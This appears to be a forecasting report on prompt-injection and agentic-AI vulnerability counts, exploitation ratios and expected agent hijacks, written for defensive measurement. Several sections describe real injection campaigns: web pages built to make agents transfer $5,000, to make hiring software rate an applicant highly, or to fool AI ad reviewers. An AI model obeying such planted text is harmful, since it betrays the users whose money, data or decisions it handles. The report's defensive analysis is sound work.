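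Both forecast growth rates are within the range of past cases. If defences hold, the count grows by about 64% a year from 2027 to 2030, close to the 62% a year for cross-site scripting from 2002 to 2006. If adoption outpaces defences, the count roughly doubles each year from 2027 to 2030, which is slower than SQL injection's early growth.

The wide count needs a separate calculation because a fix for prompt injection would not fix path traversal or missing passwords. TrendAI's closest category, agentic AI, had 263 records in 2025. If the category grew as fast as CVE records in general in 2026, it would reach about 660 records. If it repeated its 2025 growth, it would reach about 930. This forecast assumes 800 for 2026, of which 740 are ordinary flaws.

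By 2036 the recorded number of those ordinary flaws grows about sevenfold if a fix spreads or defences hold, and 25-fold if adoption outruns defences. The sevenfold figure assumes 10 times as many products, 0.3 times as many flaws in each, and 2.3 times the chance that a flaw is found and recorded. Ordinary flaws per product fall in every case because developers already know how to prevent them and can scan for them before release.

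| Path | Probability | Strict count: 2027 / 2030 / 2036 | Wide count: 2027 / 2030 / 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix spreads | 15% | 140 / 360 / 170 | 1,600 / 4,100 / 5,400 |
| Defences hold | 55% | 140 / 630 / 870 | 1,600 / 4,300 / 6,100 |
| Adoption outruns | 30% | 190 / 1,700 / 6,700 | 2,000 / 11,000 / 25,000 |

### Where the probabilities come from

For a fix to spread, three things have to happen. Someone has to show by about 2029 that a design works for ordinary assistants (40% likely), the main frameworks have to make it the default within a couple of years after that (50%), and it has to remove at least nine-tenths of the flaws per product by 2036 (70%). Multiplying these gives an estimated 14% chance that a fix spreads.

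The three percentages are judgements, but the record of other remedies suggests they shouldn't be much higher. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed responses to AI-driven vulnerability research and rated the evidence as strong for only one, memory-safe languages. The best example of their use is Android, which has a single owner, unlike the agent frameworks.

Past flaw types offer a rough base rate for the scenario in which adoption outruns defences. October 2026 had 16,949 CVE records, so a year at that pace would have about 200,000. If the 2036 total is about the same, 6,700 records would be 3.4% of it. Only 16% of the types on MITRE's early list reached a 5% share, though somewhat more would have reached 3.4%. This forecast goes above that base rate, to 30%, because agents are spreading into many kinds of software and automated searches are inexpensive to run. Even so, 30% may be too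 high. The remaining 55% goes to the scenario in which defences hold.

Each path also needs a range around its central figure. Using log standard deviations of 0.84 for 2027, 1.0 for 2030 and 1.2 for 2036, the weighted combination for the strict count is:

| Year | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 155 | 40–630 |
| 2030 | 775 | 120–5,200 |
| 2036 | 1,200 | 80–22,000 |

The interval for 2036 extends 15-fold or more in each direction, which is wider than the ninefold range for all CVE records. The same method gives the wide count a median of about 8,900 in 2036, with an interval from 1,000 to 92,000. The upper end is plausible only if the total number of CVE records also grows several-fold.

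### Compare the result with Gartner's forecasts

Most of the widely quoted forecasts about agents come from Gartner, which sells research and advice to executives and technology suppliers. Forecasts of fast adoption and of serious danger both help sell that advice. They could still be right, but readers can't check them the way they can check a forecast of CVE records.

The best-known one says that a quarter of enterprise breaches will trace back to the abuse of AI agents by 2028. The number has stayed the same for two years while the description around it has changed:

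- In December 2024, according to Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back* (2024), the abuse could come from outside attackers or malicious insiders.
- In June 2026, Gartner (2026) attributed the 25% to poor machine identities and a lack of policy controls that take account of context.
- In October, Gibson (2026), in *These are Gartner’s top strategic technology trends for 2027*, reported the cause as unmanaged machine privileges and old credential practices.

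The theft of an agent's password would count under the newer descriptions even without any prompt injection, so the forecast matches neither the strict nor the wide count. The forecast also comes with no dataset that could be used to check it in 2028. In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that half of all incident-response effort would concern custom-built AI applications by 2028. If agents caused a quarter of incidents and all of those involved such applications, each would have to take three times as much work as any other incident.

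Gartner's April forecast (2026) is more useful because it has a baseline. Gartner expects 15% of enterprise generative-AI applications to have at least one major security incident a year by 2029, up from 3% in 2025. It also expects 25% to have five or more minor incidents a year by 2028, up from 9%. The share of affected applications would therefore grow by about 50% a year for major incidents and 41% a year for minor ones.

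If the number of applications also grew 1.6-fold each year, the number with a major incident would rise about 33-fold in four years. The strict count rises 29-fold between 2026 and 2030 if adoption outruns defences, and about 10-fold if defences hold. Gartner's view is closest to the first of these paths, which has a 30% probability in this forecast. The comparison is rough because Gartner also counts leaks and mistakes that involve no attacker, and its release gives neither a method nor a margin of error.

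In its predictions for 2027 and beyond, Gartner (2026) expects more than 10 billion autonomous agents by the end of 2030. This forecast matters more for how many people an attack could reach than for the number of CVE records, because extra copies of a product don't add records.

Gartner (2025) also expects "guardian agents", which monitor or block other agents, to take 10–15% of the market for agentic AI by 2030. That would be consistent with a future where partial defences contain the attacks, because a company with a reliable built-in fix would have less need to buy guardian agents, but sales wouldn't show whether they work.

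### Find the input that matters most

In a formula that only multiplies, a 10% change in any input changes the answer by 10%. But some inputs are more uncertain than others, and their uncertainty depends on the year. The 2027 column below shows each input's share of the variance in the one-year forecast. The 2036 column shows each input's share of the gap, on a log scale, between the scenario where a fix spreads and the one where adoption outruns defences.

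| Source of uncertainty | 2027 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 23% | – |
| Agent products | 13% | 25% |
| Flaws per product | 13% | 63% |
| Share found | 23% | 10% |
| Share recorded | 13% | 2% |
| Yearly scatter | 15% | – |

Reading more of the 2026 records is the easiest way to improve the 2027 forecast. If that reduced the log standard deviation of the starting level from 0.4 to 0.1, the upper limit for 2027 would fall from about 560 to 480. It wouldn't help much with the 2036 forecast, where the main uncertainty is how many flaws a typical agent will have. Repeating the same scan every year would therefore help more than refining the growth curve again.

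Moving ten percentage points of probability from the path where defences hold to the path where adoption outruns them raises the 2036 median from about 1,200 to 1,600.

### Update the probabilities in 2027

Under Bayes' rule, we update the probability of each path by multiplying it by the chance of seeing the new observation on that path. We then rescale the results so they add up to 100%.

The 2027 count will be weak evidence of which path we are on. Suppose it is 400, far above every central figure. With the ranges used here, a count of 400 is only 1.4 times as likely if adoption is outrunning defences as it is otherwise, so the probability of that path rises from 30% to 38%. A burst of searching or one busy CNA could produce the same number. The count won't help distinguish a coming fix from a plateau, because both paths have the same forecast for 2027.

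A change in default designs would shift the forecast much more. Suppose that during 2027 two of the most popular agent frameworks start separating untrusted text from risky actions by default. If the chance of that is 40% in the scenario where a fix spreads, 5% where defences merely hold and 3% where adoption outruns them, then seeing it happen raises the probability of the first scenario from 15% to 62%. If it doesn't happen, that probability falls only to 10%, because a fix could still arrive later.

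Other observations deserve smaller changes:

| Observation in 2027 | Probability to raise | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| New attackers, given time to adapt, rarely hijack agents from several vendors | Fix spreads | The tests may leave out weaker products |
| Agents released in 2027 have fewer flaws than 2026 agents had at the same age, under equal searching | Defences hold, or fix spreads | The products may differ in complexity |
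| The number of products in real use more than doubles, and flaws per product don't fall | Adoption outruns | Directories may count abandoned products |
| Most new records concern products with hardly any users | Adoption outruns, slightly | Automated scans can cause this without new flaws |
| CVE records of all kinds fall sharply after the 2026 surge | None; lower the share found on every path | A backlog may simply have ended |

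The forecaster should write down these rules and the likelihoods before the 2027 data arrive. Afterwards, they could too easily decide that a surprising count was what they had expected all along under their favourite path.

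## Convert recorded flaws into expected attacks

Attackers never use most recorded flaws, but they use a few of them thousands of times, so even an accurate count of CVE records is a weak guide to harm. To estimate attacks, a forecaster needs to know how many agents people run, how much malicious content those agents read and how often that content works.

### Interpret the 1.4% exploitation ratio

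VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws for which it has evidence of real attacks. Garrity (2026) reports in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that the list gained 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVE records published in those six months. The ratio was 2.7% in the second half of 2023.

The longer edition, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), shows that 148 of the 495 flaws (30%) had been public for more than a year, so the 1.4% is not the chance that attackers will exploit a newly recorded flaw. Tracking only the flaws recorded in a single year avoids this mismatch. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports VulnCheck's 2025 figure of 422 exploited flaws out of more than 40,000. That share may still rise as evidence of later attacks appears.

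The ratio fell because CVE publications rose 45% while VulnCheck added 10% more flaws to its list than in the previous half-year, so the fall doesn't mean that attackers became less active. Hinton reports that additions to the US government's list also rose, by 37%, in a year when published records rose 105%. Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, according to The Record, compared with 127 in all of 2025. VulnCheck adds nearly five times as many flaws per month as Google, so a forecaster should use the same list throughout a series.

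Multiplying the strict count by 1.4% would give about one exploited flaw for 2026 and 17 for 2036. Those numbers would mean little, because the ratio comes mostly from other kinds of software. A third of VulnCheck's 495 flaws are in systems for managing websites. Attackers can find those systems by scanning the internet, but they can't find an assistant that reads someone's email that way.

An exploited flaw can also be used in one attack or hundreds. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes 1,053 attacks in November on decoy copies of a medical-records program. One flaw accounted for 594 of them and another for only one.

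### See why hijacked agents may never reach the US list

CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities is the best-known list of this type. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three requirements:

1. The flaw has a CVE number.
2. There is reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Failed attempts and attacks on decoys count, but scanning, research and demonstrations don't.
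3. There is a clear remedy, such as installing the vendor's update.

CISA wrote these criteria under an older directive, which it updated in June 2026. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) keeps the catalogue and still identifies each flaw by its CVE number.

An agent hijacking can fail all three tests. Vendors sometimes fix hosted assistants without requesting an identification number for the flaw. The attack may run no malicious code in the usual sense, because ordinary sentences can cause an assistant to forward an email using its own permissions. Once a vendor has repaired its own servers, customers have nothing to install. Flaws in downloadable agents are more likely to qualify because the agents' makers can issue an update for each one.

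In late November 2026, vuln.today showed none of its 17 prompt-injection (CWE-1427) records in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, although three had a public demonstration of the attack. This is weak evidence of safety, because if attackers exploited 1.4% of such flaws, the chance of finding none among 17 would still be 79% ($0.986^{17}$). At 95% confidence, the true share could be as high as 16%. The records are also new. Seven of the ten that the tracker displays came out on or after 13 October, so they were less than 50 days old, whereas the flaws VulnCheck added in early 2026 took a median of 80 days to go from publication to evidence of exploitation.

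The catalogue misses many attacks on ordinary software as well. VulnCheck runs decoys, real vulnerable machines that record what attackers do to them. In the first half of 2026, it saw attacks on 61 of its 495 flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of them. CISA had listed none of the eight flaws in the medical-records program.

### Separate attacks on agent software from hijacks

Attackers do exploit AI products. AI products account for 28 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws, including some in the agent OpenClaw and the workflow tool n8n. In August 2026, the security company Expel found eleven AI-related flaws in CISA's catalogue, ten of them added since March. Six were in Langflow, a tool for building agents.

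Expel describes nine of the eleven, including missing login checks, SQL injection and one case of malicious code planted in a security scanner. None of the nine depends on manipulating a model, so this exploitation belongs in the wide count. Attackers who can take over the server directly have little reason to manipulate the model. In attacks on Langflow, VulnCheck saw intruders steal credentials and install cryptocurrency-mining software.

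Expel also reports that 4.2% of the flaws in ten AI tools have "exploit evidence", three times VulnCheck's ratio. But its definition of evidence includes published demonstrations and scores that predict future exploitation. Expel counts three such flaws for nine of the tools and six for the tenth, the same number it highlights for each. The 4.2% may therefore depend more on how many flaws the article highlights than on how many attackers exploited.

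### Look for injected text in the wild

Lists of exploited flaws may miss hijacks, so forecasters can also search the content that agents read. Google searched several monthly versions of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves 2–3 billion web pages a month. It scanned for familiar injection phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the purpose of each match, and had people review the results. Many matches were articles about prompt injection. Others were pranks, attempts to promote a business or requests that AI systems stay away.

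The malicious category grew 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave the percentage without page counts, so readers can't tell how much of the rise might be chance. An increase from 50 pages to 66, for example, would be within normal variation. The archive also leaves out email, most social media, and pages behind a login.

Google judged most of the malicious text unsophisticated and saw little sign of attackers using the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025. That is somewhat reassuring, but searching for familiar phrases will mostly turn up unsophisticated attacks.

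Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) measures attacks in prompts rather than web pages. Check Point's detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. The company treats length as a sign of indirect injection, because text hidden in documents tends to be longer than what an attacker types. But a long malicious prompt could also be a jailbreak that a user pasted in, or a company's own security test. A new detector or a few new customers could also produce a large change in two months.

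Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, describes twelve cases from its monitoring of websites. One page was written to make agents send $5,000 to an attacker's account, and another to make hiring software rate the page's owner as extremely qualified. Across the wider data, the most common aim was to make a model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%). Unit 42 graded severity by what the attacker wanted, so a crude request to delete a database counts as critical even if no agent would obey it.

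The most elaborate example was a scam advertisement with 24 injection attempts on one page, aimed at AI systems that review adverts. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed ad checker. Unit 42's statement that attackers are "actively" weaponizing indirect injection is true of attempts, but the twelve cases don't show how often those attempts succeed.

More recent reports suggest that criminals are putting more effort into indirect prompt injection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. One disguised a payment scam as software documentation, and the other imitated a cryptocurrency service. Both pushed their pages up search rankings so that agents would be more likely to find them. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*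 (Underhill, August 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for this kind of attack.

Confirmed losses are much harder to find than attempts. Google's web scan can detect planted text, but not whether an agent read it or anyone lost money. Security companies that monitor customers' agents could come closer to confirming losses, but they would still need to connect a suspicious instruction to a later payment or leak.

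### Multiply agents, exposures and the hijack rate

A simple formula connects the number of attempts to the number of hijacks:

$$H = A \times m \times p$$

Here $H$ is the expected number of hijacks in a year, $A$ the number of agents in use, $m$ the number of malicious items each agent reads in a year, and $p$ the hijack rate. Take 10 million agents and the earlier example of 50,000 outside items a year, one in 10,000 of them malicious, so that $m$ is 5. With a hijack rate of 0.5%, the result is

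$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 5 \times 0.005 = 250{,}000$$

These inputs are assumptions, and the result includes every successful hijack, even pranks. To estimate harmful hijacks, the forecaster would multiply the result by the share of successful hijacks that attempt something harmful and get past any approval check.

The number of CVE records doesn't appear in the formula. A flaw affects the result only through the agents that have it and the chance that an attack on them works. One flaw in a popular assistant can therefore matter more than a hundred in agents that hardly anyone uses. The two invented changes below start from the same year and move attacks and records in opposite directions:

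| Case | Agents | Malicious items per agent | Hijack rate | Expected hijacks | New strict records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 10 million | 5 | 0.5% | 250,000 | 60 |
| More attacks, fewer records | 100 million | 10 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 40 |
| Fewer attacks, more records | 20 million | 5 | 0.05% | 50,000 | 600 |

In the second row, most people use a few hosted assistants whose vendors fix flaws quietly. Each attempt is a fifth as likely to work, but there are 20 times as many attempts. In the third row, automated scans find flaws in hundreds of obscure agents while the popular ones become much harder to hijack.

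Averages can hide where hijacks happen. Suppose nine million of the original agents have a hijack rate of 0.05% and the other million have a rate of 5%. With five malicious items each, the first group has 22,500 hijacks and the second has 250,000. The weakest tenth accounts for 92% of the total, so the forecaster should calculate each group separately and add the results. Attackers may also target the weaker group, which would increase its share.

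The inputs also affect each other. Google expects attackers to weigh the resources an attack takes against what they gain from it, and automation is reducing the resources each attempt takes. If better defences halve the hijack rate, some attackers will give up and others may send twice as many attacks.

By far the least certain input is $m$. If one outside item in a million were malicious, the starting year would have 2,500 hijacks. If the share were 1%, as a literal reading of Check Point's figure might suggest, it would have 25 million. A forecaster might reasonably be unsure of $A$ by a factor of 3, $p$ by a factor of 10 and $m$ by a factor of 100. Combining these as independent 90% ranges on a log scale gives

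$$e^{\sqrt{(\ln 3)^2 + (\ln 10)^2 + (\ln 100)^2}} \approx 190$$

so the range would run from about 1,300 hijacks to 48 million. Uncertainty about $m$ contributes 77% of the variance. Better measurements of malicious content would therefore improve this estimate far more than a better count of CVE records.

### Decide what the lack of confirmed attacks means

Confirmed hijacks may be scarce because the danger is still limited. Criminals have easier options, such as stolen passwords and unprotected servers. Much of the injected text on the web looks like experiments and pranks. People who lose money to a hijacked agent also have a reason to complain, so widespread losses would probably have led to more reports.

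The other explanation is that people rarely notice hijacks. A theft through a flaw like ShadowLeak may leave the victim no record, and a copied email remains in the inbox. VulnCheck's decoys attract people who attack servers, and web scans can't detect an injection that arrives in a private message.

A rough calculation shows how poor detection would have to be for many harmful hijacks to produce no public cases. If $H$ harmful hijacks happen in a year and each has a chance $v$ of becoming public, the expected number of public cases is $H \times v$. Finding none would suggest, at 95% confidence, that $H \times v$ is below about 3. With 250,000 harmful hijacks, $v$ would have to be below about one in 83,000. A chance that low is hard to believe for stolen payments but much more plausible for quietly copied data.

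The first explanation therefore seems stronger for payment fraud, and for injected text on public websites up to early 2026. For data theft through email and hosted assistants, poor detection is at least as plausible. Several kinds of evidence could help separate the two:

| Evidence | Result if the danger is limited | Result if detection is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy agents with fake accounts and passwords | Few working attacks arrive, and nobody uses the passwords | Attackers use passwords that only a hijacked agent could have revealed |
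| Vendors' old logs, searched again with better detectors | Few past hijacks | Many hijacks that nobody had reported |
| Agent logs from breaches with no known cause | Agents were rarely involved | Injected text often came before the breach |
| Insurance and fraud claims | Few losses involve agents, even after investigation | Investigators trace unexplained losses to agents |

Decoy agents are the easiest test for outsiders to run, but attackers who choose their victims carefully may never contact one. Vendors can collect better data because they see what real agents read. The most useful figure they could publish is the number of confirmed malicious items per million outside items, separately for email, web pages and files. They would also need people to check a random sample of the items their detectors let through, since a count of detected attacks leaves out the ones the detectors missed.
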